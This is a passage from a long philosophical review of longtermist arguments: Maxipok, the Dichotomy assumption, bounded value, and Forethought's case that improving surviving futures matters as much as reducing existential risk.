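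Dichotomy needs two further assumptions to imply Maxipok. People must be able to change the chance of ending up in the bad cluster, and differences within a cluster must be very small compared with the gap between the clusters. If all good futures were worth between 0.95 and 1, and all bad futures were worth 0, the gap would be nineteen times the width of the good cluster. Yet Strong World Government would fit inside the good cluster, and Maxipok would still give the wrong answer. For Maxipok to hold for someone who can lower existential risk by one percentage point, good futures would have to differ in value by much less than 1 per cent, unless moving the future within a cluster is harder than moving it between clusters.

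The possibility of a permanent global dictator counts against such tight clustering, because the dictator might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between. One defence of Dichotomy is moral convergence, the idea that any civilisation good enough to survive will eventually approach the best form. But a dictator could learn what is good and not care. Other defences rely on claims about value itself.

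### If value has a ceiling

Dichotomy might hold because a near-best future is easy to reach. One theory with this result is bounded total utilitarianism. Let vᵢ(o) be the wellbeing of person i in outcome o, counting zero for anyone who never exists in that outcome. The value of the outcome is

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o)),

where f always rises with total wellbeing but never passes an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of the function tanh, which flattens as it approaches 1. One unit of total wellbeing has a value of 0.76, two units 0.96 and three units 0.995. A civilisation with three units could grow a millionfold and gain only half a per cent of the maximum. If nearly every surviving civilisation got that far, nearly all of them would be about equally good.

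MacAskill and Assadi make the idea of a ceiling on value more appealing by describing a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. But for someone who maximises expected value, refusing this gamble implies only that no future is a thousand times as good. The common-sense utopia could still be worth just one five-hundredth of the best possible future.

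A ceiling on value also helps with the St Petersburg game, an old gambling puzzle in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. If heads on the first toss brings 2 units of value, heads on the second 4 and so on, the expected prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, which is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on for ever. Someone who thinks value has no limit should therefore stake any finite amount to play, however unlikely the large prizes are. With a ceiling, the expected prize is finite, so there is a limit to how much is worth staking.

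The ceiling supports Dichotomy only if it lies within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it. But if it is so low that the world is already close to it, a long future can add little, and the longtermist case for preventing catastrophe disappears.

The theory also makes the value of helping someone now depend on how happy people were in ancient societies and on whether there are flourishing civilisations on other planets, because f flattens as total wellbeing grows. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. They also argue that if the universe already contains a vast population, humans can change total wellbeing only slightly. Over such a small range f would be nearly straight, so someone who believes in a ceiling should act much as if there were none.

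That last argument depends on the shape of the curve. If f(S) = S/(S + 1) and the rest of the universe contains 1,000 units of wellbeing, a second unit from humanity adds almost exactly as much value as the first. If f(S) = tanh(S) and the rest of the universe contains a large amount of wellbeing, the second unit adds only about 14 per cent as much as the first, so the ceiling would still affect what people should do.

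A more serious difficulty is that badness seems to have no limit. In a "common-sense infernotopia", all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose a decision-maker could prevent this only by using a technology that might instead make the hell ten times as populous. If it worked, it would painlessly end civilisation beforehand. MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that she should use it only if the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten. If so, a hell ten times as populous is ten times as bad, and badness keeps growing without limit as the population grows.

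If there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad, bad futures could vary enormously in value without forming clusters. The best available action might be to make a terrible future somewhat less terrible. Survival might also have negative expected value. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if a good society around one star is close to the upper limit, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Anyone who gives the worst future a probability above one in 10²² would then have to regard extinction as better than survival, which is the opposite of what Maxipok implies.

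One commenter doubted that the future would contain many lives not worth living, because people who preferred death could choose it. The commenter made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. But beings under someone else's complete control may be unable to choose death, and the argument needs only a tiny probability that this happens on a vast scale.

### How much better the best could be

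One can also defend Dichotomy without assuming that value has an upper limit, by claiming that nearly everything a civilisation might do with its resources is worth almost nothing compared with the best thing it could do. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computing hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that filled space with it would have an enormously good future, worth far more than nearly any alternative.

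*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim the extremity of the best and defines it precisely. The definition starts with all the ways people might use resources if there is no early extinction, weighted by how likely they are. It then excludes uses with no positive value and uses at least 90 per cent as efficient as the one at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average for uses at least 90 per cent as efficient as the very best.

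Future people will choose what to make, so the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless does not support this view. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, but General Motors still makes cars. We need to compare valorium with the things future people are likely to make.

It also isn't enough to show that a few uses of resources would be far better than the average. Suppose the chance that a use is more than n times as efficient as the poorest one is 1/nᵃ. A one-in-a-million use is then a hundred times as efficient as the poorest if a is 3, a thousand times if a is 2, and a million times if a is 1. Nobody knows enough about the distant future to choose between these values of a. The true distribution can't have exactly this shape, because some uses create suffering and physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support.

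If value consists in pleasure, human experience offers some evidence that the best experiences are far better than others. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky said something similar about the few seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second, and many gave much higher ratios. But a ratio of two is far below a thousand, and people may exaggerate when they recall such moments.

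Research on perception gives some support to the opposite view. For light, sound and weight, the strength of a sensation grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus strengthens the sensation by about the same amount. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow this pattern too, which would make extreme peaks less likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests how the two kinds of evidence could be compatible. The joy of holding a new baby might be many thousands of times greater than the pleasure of ice cream, even though a parent of twins wouldn't feel twice the joy.

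People's preferences are some evidence against the view that the best possible experiences are vastly better than the best ones people have had. Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years in which you would be indifferent between living and being unconscious. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so someone who prefers the ten good years seems to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are either better or at least not clearly worse.

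But they also suspect that our imaginations may fail us here. Evolution didn't shape humans to be happy. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring within minutes but can't gain as much in that time, which may explain why it is easier to cause terrible pain than rapturous joy. Other kinds of minds might have joys as intense as our worst agonies. The choice also involves the best of human experience, whereas a typical future use of resources might produce much less pleasure. The extremity of the best could then be true even if the best possible experience were only a hundred times better than ours.

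The evidence is weaker still if pleasure isn't the only good. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, for example, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful possible object would be a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the whole claim.

### Dividing up the future

Even if valorium is vastly better than everything else, only some of the groups that settle space might want to produce it. Suppose those groups control a share s of all resources, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. The future is then worth s + (1 − s)/1,000 of the best possible one, which is about 30 per cent if the share is 30 per cent and about 31 per cent if it is 31. So the value could be almost anything from zero to the maximum, and slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values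 would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. Individuals might also divide their wealth between selfish and moral purposes.

This argument is a stronger objection to Dichotomy than the doubts about valorium, because it holds even if valorium is as good as its defenders think. It would fail if one group took everything and used it all in the same way. It is also less convincing if value has a ceiling, since a small share devoted to good purposes might be enough to get close to it. Even then, other groups might use their shares to cause suffering, and the total could be anything from fairly good to dreadful.

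One commenter on the summary, probably Jordan Arel, thought the extremity of the best very likely. Arel researches "Deep Reflection", meaning processes for working out how to reach the best achievable future. The commenter was pessimistic about achieving a future worth far more than zero without such a process, because a few mistakes about what matters could remove nearly all the value. But the commenter also said that much depends on what percentage of resources people use in line with the process's conclusions. That percentage can take any value, so even someone who accepts the extremity of the best may have reason to reject Dichotomy.

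### Doubt about the theories

Nobody can be sure whether value has a ceiling or how good valorium would be, and this uncertainty tends to weaken Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. On one, the future is worth either 0 or 1, and on the other, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. There is then a 40 per cent chance that the future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so intermediate values are no longer excluded. If the same amount is at stake on both theories, this person should halve their estimate of what trajectory work achieves, not ignore it.

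MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that the amounts at stake may differ. If the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true, then Dichotomy could dominate the decision even for someone who thinks it unlikely. To find out, we would have to compare amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do this and whether it makes sense at all. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several methods. One assumes that the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes is equally large on every theory. Another assumes that a small everyday difference, such as whether someone stubs their toe today, matters equally on every theory, and measures everything else against it.

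None of these methods makes the best futures better if value has a reasonable ceiling, but the stubbed-toe method does if the extremity of the best is true. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning leads to fanaticism, in which extreme theories determine every decision however unlikely they are. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent probability to the best use of resources being 10 times as good as ordinary uses, 9 per cent to its being 1,000 times as good and 0.9 per cent to its being 100,000 times as good. Multiplying each probability by its ratio gives 9, 90 and 900, so the least likely theory has the most influence. A theory with a ratio of ten billion would have even more influence unless it was at least 100,000 times less likely than the third theory.

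As in the St Petersburg game, there is no obvious place to stop. This is a good reason to distrust the method of comparison, but it doesn't show that the best futures are only moderately better than the rest. Even if the best futures are vastly better, different groups may divide the universe among themselves.

### The defence of Maxipok

Some readers of the summary thought it argued against the wrong claim. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objected to calling Maxipok false, because a rule of thumb can't be true or false. Any such rule will sometimes give bad answers, so he thought a rule should be judged by how often it gives good ones, compared with other rules people might reasonably have adopted. He used "strong Maxipok" to mean that almost everyone trying to do the most good impartially should be guided by the rule, and this claim can be false. He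 had argued against it himself because other rules might work better, though he roughly accepted Dichotomy.

Cotton-Barratt also thought that the precise version of Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk* was much stronger than the original. The precise version says that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action with nearly the best overall impact also has close to the best existential impact. For example, an action with 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. A single exception would refute this. Cotton-Barratt wanted practical guidance for finding better actions before giving up a rule of thumb. He thought MacAskill and Assadi had offered some suggestions but had not shown that people would do better by following them than by following Maxipok.

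He is right that one invented case, such as Strong World Government, can't refute a rule of thumb. But the funder would apply the rule to many decisions. If they always followed Maxipok, they would never hire the specialist in digital rights unless the mistreatment of digital minds threatened to destroy most of the future's value. If work of this kind often achieves as much as alignment research, they will often choose badly by following the rule.

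MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", defined as events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. This covers more of what matters, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate such a percentage, so Maxipok may still be easier to apply. A reader of their newsletter objected that Maxipok isn't easy to apply either, because we don't know whether slowing AI development or continuing alignment work would reduce the risk more. The same ignorance would also make it hard to improve the future in other ways. *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes adding a second target to Maxipok, preparing the world for a good process of reflection about its future.

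Another commenter argued that Maxipok is easier for rivals to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. The commenter worried that abandoning Maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", in which one party takes a drastic step that changes everybody's situation.

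This is a good reason to negotiate treaties about survival, but it supports a narrower rule than Maxipok. Governments that agree about extinction may disagree about which other outcomes are existential catastrophes, since a regime that one government considers a permanent tyranny may be another's ideal. Governments could also improve the future in some ways without agreeing on values, for instance by temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

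Another commenter replied that dividing resources could restore Dichotomy if there were a vast number of groups, but accepted that it wouldn't work with only a few. Suppose every group has an equal share, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of using its share in the best way. The proportion of resources going to the best use typically differs from 30 per cent by about 23 percentage points with four groups, but by less than half a point with ten thousand. With that many groups, almost all surviving futures would be worth about 30 per cent of the best, and the most important task would be to avoid extinction before the groups divided up space.

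The averaging makes the total predictable, but people could still change it. If better laws or education before settlement raised every group's chance from 30 to 31 per cent, all the surviving futures would improve. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, that would add 0.008 of the value of the best future, whereas raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.003. The groups would also share a history, so their choices probably wouldn't be independent. The reply therefore succeeds only if nobody can lastingly influence the values that settlers take with them.

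Cotton-Barratt had a better argument, which uses a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggested that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes would make the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, these lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. If the authoritarian control in Strong World Government reduced the future's value by 95 per cent instead of 5 per cent, forming the world government would violate Maxipok, because it would cause one existential catastrophe for certain to remove a 1 per cent chance of another.

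Cotton-Barratt presented this as an intuition, without evidence that moderately harmful lock-ins are rare. He also accepted exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't. But if he is right about most cases, a funder who follows Maxipok can still fund efforts to prevent a permanent dictatorship or a disastrous law on digital minds. The weaker Dichotomy would then support using Maxipok as a guide to preventing harmful lock-ins, but it wouldn't justify ignoring everything except extinction and AI takeover.

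It helps less with futures that are mediocre by default. In MacAskill's illustration, a future that avoids near-worthlessness is worth a tenth of the best feasible one. A defender of Maxipok could say that permanently losing the other nine-tenths is also an existential catastrophe. But then avoiding existential catastrophe would require achieving a very good future, and following Maxipok would mean doing much the same work as MacAskill recommends.

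## Improving the futures in which humanity survives

Even if every mediocre future counts as a catastrophe, it still matters how much value these futures lose and whether anyone can recover it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that they lose most of the value possible, and that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important as making survival more likely. Forethought released the series in August 2025 as five essays and a supplement. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays.

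### Surviving and Flourishing

The series calls the two numbers in MacAskill's illustration Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). S is the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do. They correspond to P and K in the formula from *Beyond Existential Risk*, and the expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

The supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), assigns a value of 0 to the total extinction of Earth-originating life and 1 to a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It counts a future as nearly worthless if its value is within a thousandth of zero. The model assumes that nobody today can change the risk of catastrophe in later centuries. As in Thorstad's model, a high later risk makes it less valuable to survive this century, but here it also reduces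 the value of improving the future by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the two.

In the illustration, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Removing all the risk would raise the expected value from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Nobody will achieve either, but small increases in F also add more value than equal increases in S. Raising F by 0.01 adds as much as raising S by 0.08, and raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk.

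The ratio of 8 comes from comparing equal percentage-point changes, and the ratio of 36 comes from comparing equal shares of each problem. Forethought prefers the second comparison, which makes sense if the same effort solves about the same share of either problem.

The result depends heavily on F. If S stays at 0.8 but F is 0.5, raising S to 1 adds 0.1 and raising F to 1 adds 0.4, so the ratio falls from 36 to 4. The table shows this case, one where F is 0.9, and the estimates in the series and its supplement.

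| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio | Points of S worth one point of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 99 |

Flourishing has greater scale than survival whenever F is lower than S. Forethought's estimates of the ratio of flourishing's scale to survival's range from 1.9 to 9,801, and it settles on about 100. But it never considers an F above 0.5, so these estimates don't cover the view of someone who expects survivors to do well.

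These sums hold only if the worlds a survival project saves are as promising as surviving worlds in general. Philip Trammell argued in 2018 that they are probably worse, and Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely kinds of world. A well-run world has an F of 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a badly run world has an F of 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The averages are still 10 and 20 per cent. But 19 in 20 catastrophes happen in badly run worlds, so preventing one saves a future worth only 1.9 per cent on average, about a fifth of the 10 per cent average. The correlation could also run the other way. If much better algorithms are possible, AI could become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with each computer. Forethought thinks Trammell's effect is stronger, but calls the matter debatable.

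Preventing extinction is also less valuable if another civilisation would replace ours. MacAskill expects that another species on Earth would probably build one after humans died out, and he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. If both chances are 50 per cent, there is only a 25 per cent chance that no one would replace us. If the replacements would be as good as humans, preventing extinction is then worth about 75 per cent less than it would be if no one could replace us.

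The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned the first of these estimates in the Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices debate in March 2025. Participants had to say whether an extra unit of effort does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by increasing the value of the future if we survive. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion that was part of the debate, he found it reasonably plausible that evolution would not produce a second technological culture. If so, a pandemic that killed all humans would end intelligent life on Earth.

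In the debate, extinction meant the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including digital minds. Moorhouse put the chance of this happening by 2100 at much less than 1 per cent. MacAskill gave 1 to 5 per cent for an event this century after which technological life never returns. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, thought there was a 90 per cent chance that, without one, superintelligence would wipe out the biosphere this century, and he didn't expect the AI systems left behind to matter morally. If S is only 0.1 and F is also 0.1, perfect survival and perfect flourishing would each add 0.09. Even on a forecast as bleak as Colbourn's, then, survival offers the larger gain only if F is above 0.1. His case for working on survival first would have to rest on that or on survival being easier to improve.

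### Why a surviving future might lose most of its value

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that few likely futures come close to the best possible one unless people deliberately aim for it. The paper points out that on many moral views, the present world is already disastrously flawed. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year. People who care equally about everyone in the world object that millions of children die of easily preventable diseases, and people who care about animals object that factory farms keep tens of billions of them in misery. These views can't all be right, but on each of them a rich society has lost much of its potential value through something most of its members accept.

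To show how one flaw can do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If the third score were 0.9, the product would be 0.64.

Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected product is then ½ to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, whereas one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more. The average future is therefore worth about 6 or 7 per cent of an exceptionally good one. That is close to what MacAskill believes about the real future, but the agreement means little, because the number of factors is arbitrary. Two factors would give an expected product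 of 0.25, and ten would give about 0.001. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If a society's wisdom determined how well it did on every factor, so that all five scores were always equal, the expected product would be 0.17.

How well the future goes may depend partly on how we treat digital minds. If the law treats them as software that people own, they may suffer, or have much worse lives than they could have had. But if they get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote everyone else. This would lose most of the future's value if something about human values is especially important. The funder's specialist in digital rights could therefore do harm by winning digital minds too many rights or too few.

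Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, raises a similar problem. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the best future might contain vast numbers of people with modest wellbeing, and a small population of very happy people would miss almost all the possible value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its lifetime wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value. A future full of happy but very short-lived digital minds could therefore be excellent on the total view but worse than a future with no one in it on a critical-level view.

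How people divide up space could matter as much. If whoever arrives first can claim a star system, a few people could end up owning nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share that they can't easily trade, much of space may go to people who waste it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of the universe untouched, but anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing people is better than bare rock would see that as an enormous loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe choice that most reasonable moral views would accept.

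They also ask whether any plausible theory of value makes a great future easy to reach. If value rises in proportion to resources, a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A ceiling on value makes a great future easier to reach only in some cases. Suppose a theory limits the value of good things and the badness of bad things separately, then adds the two. If a happy society around one star gets more than halfway to the upper limit, an equal amount of suffering gets more than halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then lose over half the achievable value if one part in 10²² of it were bad.

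Great futures do become easy to reach if the theory subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to offset them has zero value, and adding one happy solar system makes it almost as good as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible.

Their own view also has implications that are hard to accept. If value grows in proportion to size, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is worse than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of one twenty times as large and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. In the symposium, MacAskill found this problematic, but he thought theories that avoid it also had serious problems. If every theory has strange implications, having them isn't a strong reason to reject the few theories that imply great futures are easy to reach.

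A low F doesn't mean that life would be bad. Answering readers' questions in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in 2026, Moorhouse said that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best would still contain real joy and freedom, even though it might sound empty. He added that this joy and freedom could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

### Whether later people would agree on what is good

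Even if great futures are rare, later generations might work out what is good and pursue it without our help. F would then already be high, and the main task would be to ensure that those generations exist. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which MacAskill wrote with Moorhouse, calls this scenario "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Most people with power would have to reach the same moral view, that view would have to be right, and they would have to want to act on it.

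People already agree on the value of things such as health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might contain no friendships or achievements, and someone who values those would think it a waste.

Past moral progress offers some hope too, but some of that progress came from outside pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many groups also won better treatment by campaigning for it. Chickens can't do this, and digital minds might not either, because a company could design them never to complain.

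Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and reasoning, which cause many moral disagreements. But people might ask them only for help with goals they already have, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. People with more wealth than they could spend on themselves might use the rest to help others. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what that wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. They reinvest much of their income, so gifts are a larger share of what they spend, perhaps 20 to 50 per cent. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting twice as many blissful copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival.

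Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, careful thinkers might all discover them, but the truth could be so strange that few people would want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different feelings and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became strict utilitarians about pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them with the fewest resources.

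Some readers of a draft replied that, after reflection, they would still want other people to get what those people want, so disagreement would do less harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old's certainty that she and her classmate will be best friends for ever. The comparison is fair if reflection changes people as much as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, but there is no evidence either way, because nobody has reflected for a million years with superintelligent help.

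### Trade between groups with different values

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more likely route to a great future is for only some people to find the right values and then bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants the largest possible happy population. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who value only pleasure and people who value wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

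Trade achieves much less when both sides always want more resources and would use them differently. Two religious groups that each want the whole universe to worship its own god have little to offer each other, though either could make a good deal with a group that cares mostly about the Earth's environment. How well the right values do then depends on how much their supporters own at the start. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a hundred is altruistic, altruists will make up about a tenth of the people who always want more. The altruists would still have to agree on what is good.

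Threats could turn bargaining into a source of harm. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to torture many animals unless he hands over his resources. Whether he gives in or she carries out the threat, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If carried-out threats use 1 per cent of all resources, and the suffering they cause counts as much as happiness, they reduce the future's value by about two percentage points. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the future's overall value is negative.

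Trade also works less well when power is concentrated, because a few rulers are less likely to include anyone with the right values. A majority could ban things that only a minority values. The timing of a bargain matters too, because people who would settle for a comfortable life today may want galaxies once they are rich.

These arguments have changed MacAskill's estimate of F. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put it below 1 per cent. The possibility of convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further work lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent. He did not calculate this range, and someone more optimistic about trade could reasonably choose 30 or 50 per cent.

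### Whether anyone can make a difference

MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his case. One difficulty, which Oscar D raised, is that more people will support work on survival. If Americans value their lives at roughly $10 million each, as their government assumes, they should together be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. There is almost no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well. Two participants in the symposium doubted the trillion-dollar figure, because officials designed the $10 million estimate for comparing much smaller risks. But even if the figure is far too high, it is easier to interest people in their own survival than in the distant future.

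Improving the future also tends to require cooperation. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, whereas rights for AI systems or rules about space need new laws and often treaties. Some people will oppose rights for AI systems because they profit from systems that have none. There may also be too little time, since AI safety took many years to become an established field and superintelligence could arrive before a new field gets that far. Forethought says the most neglected work of this kind looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

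In the symposium, Mogensen made the same objection as Hutchinson, that improvements to values and institutions may fade, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, so an improvement could become permanent too. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, but he said he hadn't thought about it much.

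In reply to the general worry, Forethought argues that problems differ less in tractability than people think. If each doubling of resources solves 10 per cent of a typical problem, it would solve 1 per cent of a problem that is ten times less tractable. Solving a tenth of the harder problem would then take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Forethought thinks few problems are that hard unless they are impossible in principle or nobody has any idea how to approach them.

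It also relies on the history of work on AI takeover risk. A decade ago, hardly any organisation worked on this risk, and MacAskill doubted that such work could achieve much. Researchers then learned more about the problem, machine learning advanced, and new organisations gave people somewhere to work. Forethought expects work on improving the long-term future to develop similarly, starting with smaller versions of later problems, such as who may own minerals from asteroids and what values to give today's AI systems. This history is encouraging, but it is only one example, and people are more likely to remember fields that succeeded than fields that failed.

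Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and these differences roughly cancel out. Since it also thinks the scale is about 100 times greater, its guesses imply that extra effort on flourishing does about 100 times as much good as extra effort on survival. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", so it doesn't seem to take its guesses literally. The case for flourishing is also weaker if F is higher. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.5, the difference in scale is only fourfold. In that case, if work on flourishing is 10 times more neglected but 100 times less tractable, work on survival does 2.5 times as much good.

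### Who decides what counts as better

Another objection is that people who set out to improve the future will impose their own values on it. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser who took part in the symposium, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with a certain set of values. He called this view cynical and oversimplified, but said it was roughly his own.

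*Convergence and Compromise* considers a version of this worry. If people's values never converge, someone who wants a great future by their own standards might do best to seek personal power. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power and, thanks to trade, the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you controlled everything. Increasing your power a hundredfold would add only about a millionth of that maximum value. But if values converge widely, and S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, raising S by one hundred-thousandth would add just as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think one person's career could add more than that, so they recommend acting as though convergence is possible.

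They acknowledge that this calculation works only for people who aren't already very powerful. The head of a leading AI company or a superpower might multiply their power by a much smaller factor and still gain far more. The argument therefore gives such people the least reason for restraint, even though their restraint matters most.

In the 2026 thread, a reader named Rafael raised a more practical doubt. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, attempts to reach a near-best future will probably fail, so it might be wiser to make reliable improvements to the society we have. Moorhouse agreed that the plan with the highest chance of a great future could be a bad one, since it might mean giving someone enormous power and hoping they use it well. He sees aiming for a near-best future as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and hopes that it usually leads to the same actions as gradual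 improvement, such as avoiding concentrations of power. Rafael also raised the philosopher Gerald Gaus's problem that the nearest improvement may take us further from the best society. For example, a law that classed digital minds as property but required owners to treat them kindly might help them now and make it harder to recognise them as persons later.

### Futures worse than nothing

Forethought's model assumes that F is positive and multiplies scores between 0 and 1, so the result can never be negative. But some surviving futures could be worse than extinction. If nine in ten surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average and the tenth is worth −1, F is 0.09 − 0.1, or −0.01. Raising the chance of survival would then lower the expected value of the future. Moorhouse said in the thread that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them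 unimportant or very unlikely.

MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, so he tentatively ranks making good futures better above reducing s-risks. But a little suffering could change the result. If the good things in a future were worth a tenth of the best feasible future, and 1 per cent of all resources went to producing suffering as intense as the greatest happiness, the suffering would cancel out all the good at MacAskill's highest weight.

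The possibility of terrible futures weakens the case for survival more than the case for improving the future, because raising F helps whether F starts above or below zero. That possibility does change which improvements are most urgent, since preventing the worst futures could raise F more than making good futures excellent.

### Leaving it to wiser people

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who works for Forethought, defends the series in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* against the objection that the best plan might be to survive and let later generations decide, if they will understand ethics better than we do. The reply is that people seldom consult the wise before making important choices. People built the first factory farm without seeking moral advice, and few might stop eating meat even if a superintelligent adviser condemned it. People may also settle space before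 any AI can answer the moral questions involved.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten. The post gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, survival brings a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future, and all other surviving futures are worth 1 per cent as much. Bentham's Bulldog calculates that this extinction risk loses as much value as lowering the chance of a near-best future by 1.9 per cent. The example's figures actually give about 1.2 percentage points, which slightly strengthens the post's case for improving the future.

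People today can try to improve the distant future without choosing its values. In MacAskill's viatopia, later people would make that choice, so he partly agrees with those who would leave it to them. But he and they disagree about whether survival alone is enough for later people to choose well.

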